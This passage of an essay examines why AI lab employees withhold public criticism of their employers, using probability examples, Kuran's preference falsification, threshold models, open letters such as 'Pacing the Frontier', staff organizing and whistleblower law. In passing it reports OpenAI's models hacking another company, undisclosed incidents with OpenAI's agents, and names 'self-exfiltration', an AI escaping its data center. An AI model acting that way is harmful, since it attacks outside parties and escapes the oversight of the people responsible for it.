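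In the last row, criticism is very slightly reassuring, because a lab whose staff complain openly probably has only small flaws. An employee who weighs the size of a flaw against the harm of publishing it will tend to produce the pattern in the third row, which gives outsiders fairly good evidence. An employee who acts on a general feeling that bad news hurts the mission may produce the fourth. Outsiders can't easily tell which kind of loyalty a lab's staff have.

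Outsiders also can't count on outside experts to supply the criticism that insiders withhold. In *Akash's Shortform*, Akash argues that criticism of AI labs is a public good that people have too little incentive to provide, because everyone benefits from it while the critic bears the burden. Akash adds that many people entering AI safety hope to work at a lab one day, which gives them a reason to be careful about what they say beforehand.

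### Praise from the same staff

A lab that is behaving well loses more from this than one that isn't. Suppose some employees publicly praise their lab 90 percent of the time when it deserves it and 70 percent of the time when it doesn't, since any large company has sincere enthusiasts. Suppose also that praise and criticism are independent once we know how the lab is behaving. If staff speak freely, an outsider who finds praise and no criticism should be 84 percent confident that the lab is behaving well:

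(0.9 × 0.8) / (0.9 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2) = 84%

If loyalty silences three quarters of the critics, the figure is only 60 percent:

(0.9 × 0.95) / (0.9 × 0.95 + 0.7 × 0.8) = 60%

When some insiders hold back criticism, outsiders learn less from the praise other insiders write, because they can no longer assume that a colleague who disagreed would have said so. This is true even if the enthusiasts would have written the same words, and meant them equally, had critics spoken freely.

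A careful lab has a selfish reason to want its staff to criticize it publicly. The essay that started the September 2025 debate about speaking out asked influential employees to press their labs for a policy of no official retaliation, and to announce publicly if they failed. Such a policy would help employees who are afraid, but it would do little about those who keep quiet out of loyalty. Outsiders would need to see some staff criticize particular decisions before they could infer much from the silence of the rest.

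An employee who withholds a criticism to protect Anthropic's reputation also makes it slightly harder for the company to prove that it deserves it, which counts against staying silent for fear of weakening the safer lab. Hubinger's defense of the company is more persuasive because he admitted in the same post that Anthropic has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence.

### Doubts that nobody voices first

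Silence at a lab could also hide a doubt that most of the staff share. Preference falsification means misrepresenting one's opinion in public because of social pressure. In *Sparks and prairie fires*, Kuran (1989) used it to explain why revolutions surprise almost everyone. People who have come to dislike their government hide this as long as the opposition looks weak, which keeps the opposition looking weak.

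Even the best-informed people can be fooled. A CIA study called Iran an island of stability in September 1977, 16 months before the Shah fled. In the spring of 1978, Ayatollah Khomeini, who was leading the movement against the Shah, told close associates that the Shah would put down the unrest. Kuran gives similar examples from France in 1789 and Russia in 1917.

In his model, each person weighs reputation against integrity. Applied to a lab, let S be the share of colleagues an employee expects to criticize some policy, and let x be how strongly she privately opposes it, from 0 to 1. F and f are the social rewards of siding with the critics and with the company, which grow with the size of each camp. N is the satisfaction of saying what she thinks. She joins the critics if

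F(S) + N(x) > f(1 − S) + N(1 − x)

To put numbers on it, suppose that each camp offers 10 points multiplied by its share of the staff, and that speaking exactly as she believes is worth 5 points. The condition becomes

S > 0.75 − 0.5x

Someone wholly opposed to the policy (x = 1) speaks once she expects 25 percent of her colleagues to do the same, while someone mildly opposed (x = 0.6) speaks only once she expects 45 percent to. If every employee is wholly opposed but expects only 10 percent of the others to speak, nobody speaks, and each takes the others' silence as proof that she was right to expect little support.

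A lab employee can usually say nothing, unlike Kuran's citizens, who have to back one side, so most loyal silence is self-censorship. She engages in preference falsification when she tells an interviewer that she is confident in a plan she privately doubts. To be convincing, she will probably also have to hide the facts behind her doubt. Such concealment also matters inside a company that has grown as fast as Anthropic, because new recruits learn about its weaknesses largely from what longer-serving colleagues are willing to mention.

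There is some evidence of preference falsification at labs, though it comes from a critic. One of the essay's two authors described a conversation he said he'd had, in some form, with many friends at labs. The friend would prefer an international agreement to stop the race but won't say so publicly for fear of losing face with colleagues, or even being fired. The author changed details to protect people and was trying to persuade his readers, so his account is not equivalent to a survey. But it does match the fear Richard Ngo remembered from OpenAI.

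Kuran's model fits fear better than it fits mission loyalty. People in the model consider only their reputation and integrity, and ignore the effect of their speech on society because one voice hardly matters. A loyal employee keeps quiet because she thinks her voice might matter. She might still speak up after others do, because if ten colleagues have already published a criticism, most of the damage to the lab is done and an eleventh adds little. But she might instead reason that a lab under attack can't withstand more criticism, and become more determined to stay silent as the number of critics grows. In that case, a few early critics would not start a bandwagon.

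### How many voices it takes

Soares and Nanda disagreed about whether a dozen outspoken employees could change a lab, but both might be describing the same lab accurately. *What Cascade Theories Don't Tell Us* (Slee, 2012) describes the threshold models of Mark Granovetter and Thomas Schelling, in which each person acts only after a certain number of others have. Very small differences in these thresholds can determine whether everyone acts or hardly anyone does.

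Suppose 100 employees share a doubt. Twelve will voice it regardless, 30 will join once 10 others have spoken, and the remaining 58 will join once 40 have. The first 12 bring in the 30, which makes 42, enough to bring in the other 58. Now suppose the group of 30 needs 15 others instead of 10. The 12 speak, nobody follows, and outsiders conclude that the lab has a dozen discontented employees, even though all 100 still share the doubt.

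A list experiment can detect a hidden opinion without asking anyone to admit to it. Half the respondents, chosen at random, see a list of harmless statements and report only how many they agree with. The other half see the same list with one sensitive statement added, such as "My lab should not be building its next model". If the first group agrees with 2.1 statements on average and the second with 2.5, about 40 percent of staff agree with the sensitive one, and nobody can tell which staff they are. The estimate is rough, with a margin of error of around 12 percentage points if each group has 500 people and answers typically vary by about one statement. Employees who don't want outsiders to know what share of staff agree could still refuse to take part.

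Even a survey wouldn't necessarily create common knowledge, which exists when everyone knows something, knows that everyone else knows it, and so on. A worried engineer may suspect most of her colleagues share her worry, but if she isn't sure they know this about one another, she can't predict how they would react if she spoke. A private group chat creates common knowledge among its members, but not among the rest of the company, the staff of other labs and the government. When Coxon took the group chat public, as one of his colleagues put it, outsiders also learned that lab staff had been talking this way, and the staff knew that outsiders knew.

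Common knowledge matters most when people want to act only if others do. The essay compared the labs to hunters who can each catch a rabbit alone but can catch a stag only together. Suppose stopping is worth 10 to each lab if they all stop and 0 otherwise, while racing is worth 4 whatever the others do. Each lab should stop if it is more than 40 percent sure that the rest will. If the staff of every lab want to stop but think there is only a 30 percent chance that the others will, they all keep racing.

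At least one person seems to be in this position. The Anthropic capabilities researcher who said in the debate that a global moratorium would be an improvement added that they would probably quit if large fractions of staff at other labs felt the same. They stayed because they didn't believe meaningful groups elsewhere did. If people at OpenAI and Google DeepMind privately agree, their silence is helping to keep this researcher at work on more capable models. But the researcher may be right that they think differently.

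### How officials interpret the silence

Soares was mostly worried about governments. Lab staff often say that AI is very risky, but he distinguished this from begging the world to stop every lab, including their own. He thought such a plea followed from what many of them believe, so outsiders notice when they don't make it. He said he had heard that sort of response from several elected officials, and he thought this silence was one reason policymakers were confused about whether the dangers were real. Nanda asked to hear more about the conversations with officials, but Soares's reply was about culture inside the labs, so we have only his brief mention of them.

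A participant on Soares's side had heard something similar secondhand. When some politicians learn that many experts take extinction seriously, they ask whether those experts want to stop or just want more money. The question is sensible, because a lab would also say "AI could kill everyone" if it wanted to lead the race or get rules that suited it. Politicians can't tell these motives apart from a general warning by Anthropic's staff, but they would find it hard to mistake a request to halt Anthropic along with the other labs for advertising.

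Nanda thought audiences should always assume that someone speaking publicly for a large company isn't fully speaking their mind. He said companies tend to let employees give interviews only if they trust them not to produce an embarrassing headline. Press offices often insist on the right to edit a podcast, and podcasters who want more guests from the same lab have a reason to agree. Researchers also learn to choose dull words, such as "self-exfiltration" for an AI escaping from its data center. Nanda said that he tells the truth in interviews and avoids subjects where he can't say anything worthwhile. He conceded that people who took one of his recent podcasts as his full opinion might draw wrong conclusions, but he thought the risk was worth taking.

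In the earlier example, an official who assumes that lab staff speak freely will put the chance of bad behavior at 20 percent when it should be 46. Discounting, as Nanda advises, would correct that mistake and protect her from false confidence. But 46 percent is close to the 50 percent she started with, so she still doesn't know how the lab is behaving, and only the staff can give her that information.

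Nanda also argued that a few more warnings would change little. Famous scientists such as Geoffrey Hinton were already giving them, and lab chief executives weren't calling for a halt. Even if half of all lab safety staff demanded one, he said, many of the others would disagree, and officials would hear experts arguing with one another. He asked critics to remember that a quiet colleague may simply disagree with them, and any theory of hidden opinions has to allow for that. Still, an official who learned that half of a lab's safety researchers wanted it to stop would know something very important, whatever the other half thought.

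The debate also showed how hard it is to speak plainly. One lab employee wrote that racing to build superintelligence before anyone knows how to keep it from killing everyone seemed really bad, and that he wished people could coordinate to avoid it. Some readers took this as a call to stop racing now. Nanda thought the literal statement was so mild that even someone who believed labs should in practice just race could agree with it. When safety researchers disagree about what a colleague meant, outsiders such as a senator's aide are unlikely to understand him any better.

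Officials may also draw conclusions from safety researchers' decisions to stay. Soares argued that having alignment researchers at the labs makes the AI race look responsible, and that policymakers would be startled if those researchers all resigned over the race. Nanda doubted this. Policymakers also count much ordinary commercial work as alignment, such as training a model not to flatter its users. Most people who do that work don't think much about catastrophe and wouldn't leave, so a company could still point to a large alignment staff.

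After Coxon resigned, three senators united behind one bill, roughly as Soares would have predicted. But the Hugging Face break-in that summer may have influenced them as much as the employees' warnings did.

### Whether silence misleads the public

If a lab's technology might kill people who have no say in building it, its employees may owe those people more candor than an ordinary company's staff owe its customers. Soares came close to saying this when he expressed unease about alignment researchers who keep their jobs and podcast appearances on condition that they never call the situation insane, even if they believe it is. He thought they would be helping to mislead the world, and that it would be better to resign and give the condition as the reason.

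His argument is strongest about people who speak selectively. A listener who hears an hour of cheerful discussion about alignment methods will probably assume that the speaker thinks the problem is under control. If the speaker privately sees a substantial chance of catastrophe, the listener can come away with a false belief that the speaker could easily have corrected, even if every sentence in the interview is true.

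The opposing argument is that people can keep their opinions to themselves without deceiving anyone. Employees in every industry accept limits on what they say about their employers, and most adults know it. Before joining Anthropic, Carlsmith told his readers that he wouldn't feel obliged to speak out whenever he disagreed with it, so they shouldn't take his silence as approval. Nanda regarded his own restraint as ordinary professional conduct. He thought a worried researcher should mainly ask whether working at the lab reduced the danger overall, and that media appearances were a small part of his own effect on it. Someone who sincerely doubts that a ban would work also misleads nobody by not calling for one.

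Both answers can be right about different employees. Someone who never discusses her lab in public hasn't told anyone that it is safe. But an employee who gives reassuring interviews and leaves out her main worry has misled at least the listeners who don't know to discount what she says, and it is no excuse that other listeners do.

Normal corporate caution is also a weaker reason for staff to hold back at Anthropic than at most companies. Carlsmith thinks the company's warnings about AI are unusually credible, and much of its influence on governments depends on officials believing that its people say what they think. If staff expect the public to discount their remarks about Anthropic, as it would any employee's remarks about an employer, they can't also expect full trust when they say that AI is dangerous and that Anthropic is the right company to build it.

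## Ways of criticizing that cost the lab less

Staff who want officials and the public to believe them can criticize in ways that do their lab less harm. They can criticize every lab at once, compare their own with its rivals, agree on what they may publish before they join, or decide in advance what would make them speak out. Each approach eases some of the three fears (weakening the lab, helping its opponents, losing influence inside it), but usually loses something that makes an insider's criticism useful.

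### One letter from competing labs

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its models had hacked another company, employees of competing labs published *Pacing the Frontier*. They wrote that AI companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, that progress might then outrun anyone's ability to control the results, and that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. They asked the US government to back international work on technical and regulatory tools that could "deliberately pace the frontier" of automated AI research, but they didn't ask anyone to slow down yet.

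The letter had 1,134 signers on its first day. *Pacing the Frontier — signatories and comments* (akrolsmir, 2026), a copy of that day's list, lists 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. The rest worked for smaller developers or for companies such as Microsoft and Amazon. Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI signed. The programmer Simon Willison put the total at 1,324 a few days later.

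The two labs with the most signers endorsed the request. OpenAI said it hoped to contribute to government-led work, and Anthropic said it was glad to see broad agreement on the need for tools to pace AI development, "including the ability to slow it" (Gold, 2026, *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*). Meta declined to comment. *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (Axios, 2026) reports that Altman told reporters OpenAI had helped shape the wording.

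Signing such a letter hardly weakens the safer lab, because everything in it that applies to Anthropic also applies to OpenAI. An actual slowdown could affect developers unequally, since those further back or abroad could catch up if an agreement bound only the leading labs. One OpenAI signer, Dylan Moore, added that the United States should keep its edge. But the signers asked only for the means of making an agreement, and whoever writes one can try to address that imbalance.

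Opponents could attack the letter as regulatory capture, since it was a request to Washington from the heads of the biggest AI companies. Another OpenAI signer, Joseph Krisciunas, called his own endorsement "a bit conflicted" for a similar reason. But opponents learned nothing from the letter about any one lab's failings.

An employee also risks little of her influence by signing something that her chief executive has signed. Even so, almost a quarter of the first-day signers (267), including many at Anthropic, withheld their names. They may have worried about strangers online or future employers rather than their managers.

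Neel Nanda, who had defended staying quiet in 2025, signed the letter under his own name. In 2025 he had also doubted that anyone could find 50 lab employees willing to call publicly for a shutdown. The letter drew more than 1,000 signatures, but its request was far milder, so he may still be right about a shutdown.

In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, Mowshowitz admired the letter's drafting and explained how it got so many people to sign. The drafters asked for preparation rather than action, avoided words like "pause", and didn't spell out the full danger. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic, who wrote that he didn't consider the present pace dangerous, could therefore sign the same letter as Leo Gao of OpenAI, who wrote about a "deadly race".

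The letter achieved this breadth by not requiring any signer's employer to change anything. Coxon signed too, and six weeks later he resigned and wrote that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was acting responsibly, a statement Amodei could hardly have signed. Signers could be slightly more critical in their personal comments under the letter. Swante Scholz of Google worried that "my company is contributing to AI race dynamics" that make a catastrophe much more likely. Hadfield mentioned pressure on labs to cut corners, but did not say whether Anthropic had given in to it.

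Anthropic's draft federal bill, which leaked that autumn, shows how little a general endorsement commits a company to. To stop a model, the Commerce Secretary would have to personally approve a detailed case and take it to a single federal court in Washington. The government would have to prove an imminent risk and show that nothing milder would work, and the order would expire after 45 days unless the government proved the whole case again. Wiblin, in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, thinks the draft would make it extremely hard to stop a company from doing something very dangerous. Anthropic could fairly answer that the July letter was about international tools for pacing the whole field, not domestic emergency orders. But the letter gives no standard for deciding who is right. An employee who thought the draft betrayed what she had signed would have to criticize Anthropic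 by name, and would face the same fears as before.

Joint letters can be more pointed than this. When Google and OpenAI staff backed Anthropic against the Pentagon in February 2026, their employers were reportedly negotiating to accept the arrangement Anthropic had refused. The staff wrote that the government's strategy "only works if none of us know where the others stand", according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter urging limits*. The letter concerned a specific decision their executives were about to make, and acting on it wouldn't have put Google or OpenAI at a disadvantage if both had done so.

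John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder now at the lab Thinking Machines, signed *Pacing the Frontier* because he thought it would help create common knowledge that the labs may need to coordinate. It probably did to some extent. Someone at Anthropic who would stop if OpenAI's staff also wanted to stop now knows that at least 330 of them want the option of slowing down, but not how many would use it.

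### Organizing across companies

In September 2026, two days after Coxon resigned, the former OpenAI employee Pamela Mishkin announced the Coalition of Concerned AI Staff. She encouraged people who kept their jobs to ask "how to use your leverage in staying". According to The Irish Times, the group had begun as an informal project to create stronger safeguards and to help workers collectively "hold a company to its safety commitments". That aim goes further than the July letter, because each company has its own commitments. The coalition doesn't appear to have publicly confronted any company so far.

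Astral Codex Ten's *AI Company Employees Should Unionize* describes the coalition as already supporting employees and looking into ways of doing more. The blog argues that staff don't need a recognized union. Under American labor law, two or more employees acting together over their working conditions have some protection from dismissal, and many safety issues qualify, including whistleblower rules and the staffing of safety teams. Even recursive self-improvement might qualify, since it would automate the researchers' own jobs. (The law generally excludes supervisors, so it may do little for people who lead teams, like Hubinger and Marks.)

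Astral Codex Ten addresses one argument to employees who trust their company. Suppose OpenAI tells its researchers to build a model that is harder to monitor, because Anthropic will otherwise build it first. The researchers could ask their counterparts at Anthropic whether they would refuse to build it too. If both groups refuse, neither lab loses ground, and employees need not fear weakening the safer one. Executives would find such a deal harder to make. Two people told The New York Times, in a report carried by The Irish Times, that the companies feared antitrust trouble if they agreed to pause. Astral Codex Ten expects negotiations between unions to attract less scrutiny, but that is a blogger's reading of the law, and a court might object to a staff agreement whose main effect was to slow down competing products.

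A joint refusal also protects each employee's standing better than a lone complaint does, since a lab can't easily stop consulting all of its best researchers. But it hurts the lab more than a letter would if the other lab's staff break their word. Anthropic's staff would have stopped work while OpenAI's carried on, which is exactly what a loyal employee fears. Anthropic's staff would need a way to check that OpenAI's had stopped too, and few researchers can see what happens inside a rival lab.

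Obsolete, a newsletter on AI, argues that researchers are powerful now because the labs can't replace them, but that they are working to make themselves replaceable. It treats a vote by Google DeepMind's British staff to unionize as a sign that they have started to notice this. A researcher who saves her leverage for a more important moment may have much less of it by then.

### Better than its rivals, but not good enough

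An employee can also criticize her own lab and compare it with others in the same piece. When Carlsmith joined Anthropic, he wrote that he preferred it to some of its competitors but thought it had no adequate plan for superintelligence. He also expected to be substantially more worried about misaligned AI than the typical leader or colleague there, and thought he might push harder for regulation than the company did. He published this before he started, so it doesn't show how he would write about a decision he had watched from inside.

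Criticizing a lab without comparing it to its rivals can mislead people. Suppose, using invented scores out of ten, that the public rates the lab's safety practices at 7 and a rival's at 6, while the true scores are 5 and 3. If an insider publishes only her own lab's faults, readers lower its score to 5, leave the rival at 6, and conclude that the rival is safer. If she publishes both true scores, readers still rank her lab as safer and learn that both labs are worse than they thought. Publishing both harms her lab less, even though the full picture is more alarming.

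But the employee has to know the rival's score, and most staff haven't worked at both companies, as Coxon had at OpenAI and Anthropic. If an employee says the rival is at 3 when it is really at 6, her lab avoids a loss it deserves. She can limit the damage by comparing only things outsiders can check, such as whether each company has published its rules for models it uses internally.

When a critic pairs a complaint with a favorable comparison to other labs, opponents can still quote only the complaint. The vaccine experiments suggest that admitting drawbacks makes a speaker more trusted, but nobody tested whether the admission helps once an opponent quotes it out of context. The comparison does more for the critic's influence, since her managers can see that she hasn't sided with the lab's opponents. But if every complaint has to begin with praise, readers will mostly notice the praise,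 and critics will repeat out of habit a comparison that somebody ought to check from time to time.

### Terms agreed before joining

Before joining Anthropic, Carlsmith spent some time settling what he could publish. The company has to approve public writing about his work there, such as his work on the document that sets out Claude's character. He can write about anything else, including AI, provided he makes clear that he speaks only for himself. He said he would informally update the communications team on his plans, but he doesn't need its approval.

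Carlsmith didn't expect the terms of his agreement to solve everything. He mentioned informal pressure from colleagues, confidential information, lack of time, and the way an employer's name changes how readers take one's opinions. If he found that he couldn't do roughly the amount and kind of public writing he wanted, he would "view this as a strong reason to leave". This makes his agreement more useful than a bare permission, because a company can leave a permission in place while making it unpleasant to use, and he would count that as a failure too.

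An agreement like this mostly addresses the fear of losing influence. Managers who accepted the terms can't easily treat an essay as a betrayal, and the critic doesn't have to test where the limits are. It does nothing about the other fears, since rivals and lobbyists can still read a permitted essay. It also excludes the subject Carlsmith probably knows best. If he came to think that Anthropic was designing Claude's character badly, he would need Anthropic's approval to explain why.

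He seems to have used his freedom, at least on general questions. In his comment under *Pacing the Frontier*, he refers readers to a long essay on restraining AI development that he posted in March 2026, four months after he started.

Few recruits could get the terms Carlsmith got. He was a well-known writer whom Anthropic wanted, and a new graduate who asked for the same terms might seem likely to cause trouble. A lab could remove that disadvantage by offering everyone the same terms and publishing them. Outsiders would then know what its staff are free to discuss, and could learn a little more from what they don't say.

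### Conditions written down in advance

Carlsmith's condition for leaving shows how an employee can deal with the tendency to keep putting off criticism. Staying quiet until a more important issue arises makes sense only if she is likely enough to speak up then, which is hard for her to judge when each new issue seems like a bad time to speak. If she has already written down what would make her speak or resign, she only has to decide whether it has happened.

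The condition has to be something she could recognize. "If the company becomes reckless" is nearly useless, because a company can become reckless through steps that each seem reasonable. "If it releases a model before the outside evaluators have finished" is much better, but it covers only one way of going wrong. Suppose, with invented figures, that serious failings are equally likely to take any of ten forms. With only the vague rule, she would act on 20 percent of them. Now she adds specific conditions that cover four of the forms and that she would act on 80 percent of the time. Her chance of acting becomes

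0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 44%

She may treat the specific list as complete and ignore everything else. Even then, in this example, she would act on 32 percent of the failings, which is more than she would under the vague rule alone.

Some of the most important conditions are hard to write down. An interviewer asked Holden Karnofsky at what level of capability Anthropic should halt. Speaking only for himself, he said that no capability threshold would settle it. If an AI could do unlimited harm and showed concrete signs of wanting to, he wouldn't want to take part. But if nobody could tell what the AI wanted, he would ask what a pause could achieve, and whether the world would take it seriously or laugh and carry on. He didn't think he could "draw a line in the sand". He describes the problem fairly, but someone who judges the politics afresh each time can always decide that the moment is wrong.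 He could at least set a deadline in advance for making the judgment, and decide who else would see it.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy set conditions in advance, and the company rewrote them when it no longer liked what they required. An employee who privately writes down conditions for resigning can do the same without anyone noticing. It would help to leave a copy with a friend outside the lab and to explain any changes to that friend in writing. The conditions also mean little if the employee can't afford to resign. Carlsmith planned to keep his finances comfortable enough that he could leave, and could bear Anthropic's shares losing value.

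An employee who writes down the conditions under which she would publicly criticize the lab limits the harm to cases she judged worth it when she was thinking calmly. The criticism is still just as harmful to the lab when it comes. She can reduce the harm further by telling her manager the conditions, which gives the lab a chance to avoid them without any publicity. Such a threat can lose her some trust, but, as Hirschman argued, it carries more weight coming from someone who plainly doesn't want to leave.

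### The "Right to Warn" letter

In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of AI labs, 11 from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind, signed *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Six stayed anonymous, according to The Hill. The signers asked AI companies to stop using agreements that forbid criticism about risks and to set up a way to report concerns anonymously to boards and regulators. They also asked companies to support "a culture of open criticism" and not to retaliate against people who went public.

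At the time, Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* complained that people who called their company reckless had offered few details. The signers could reply that confidentiality agreements were part of what they objected to. But readers still had few details with which to judge the accusation, and they faced the same difficulty in 2026, when Coxon wouldn't give the figures behind a chart that had helped persuade him to leave.

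The letter's request about agreements has been the most successful, because OpenAI and Anthropic have both dropped their non-disparagement terms, though the scandal over OpenAI's terms began before the letter. Progress toward a culture of open criticism has been less consistent. In October 2025, 16 months after the letter, Achiam still thought he might be risking his whole career by criticizing OpenAI's subpoenas. By the following autumn, staff at several labs were publishing their fears about AI under their own names, and no reprisals are known. The share of anonymous signers also fell, from nearly half in 2024 to about a quarter in *Pacing the Frontier*, but the signers' bosses supported the later letter, so the drop overstates the labs' progress. Staff still rarely criticize a particular executive's decision in public.

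A company can also encourage criticism without changing anything in response. Amodei told Calvin that harsh criticism was healthy, but defended both rule changes Calvin had complained about. He may have been right about them. But a staff member deciding whether to speak should look at what changed after earlier complaints, since a lab can easily give critics a friendly reception.

### Why legal protection doesn't reach loyal silence

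The 2024 signers pointed out that ordinary whistleblower laws concentrate on illegal activity, while many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated. Lawmakers could fix that by protecting people who report dangerous but legal conduct. It would help employees who are afraid, but not those who keep quiet for the lab's sake. An employee who weighs both will speak only if

G > H + c

where G is the good she expects her criticism to do, H is the harm she expects it to do by setting back the lab and its mission, and c is the cost to herself. A law against retaliation lowers c. Suppose G is 2 and c is 4. If H is 1, she stays silent without the law and speaks once it has brought c down to zero. If H is 3, she stays silent either way. The law has removed the threat to her, but she still expects her criticism to do more harm than good.

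The law does little to ease a critic's fear of losing influence. It can stop a company from firing her or cutting her pay, but it can't make an executive ask for her opinion.

Letting staff talk to outside evaluators might do more. In September Amodei called for every lab to admit evaluators who would report incidents and track safety practices. He said Anthropic would do so on its own, and Altman said OpenAI would follow, according to WVIA's *Anthropic and OpenAI CEOs call for AI development to slow down* (2026). An employee who answers an evaluator's question isn't attacking her lab, because the lab invited the evaluator, and no competitor or lobbyist is listening. If every lab has evaluators asking the same questions, candor doesn't put the careful lab at a disadvantage either. Outsiders with enough access can also find things that staff haven't published. WVIA mentions independent researchers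 who discovered further incidents with OpenAI's agents and say the company had known about them and kept quiet. The public benefits only if evaluators can publish what they hear without the lab's permission, since otherwise the employee has just made another internal complaint.
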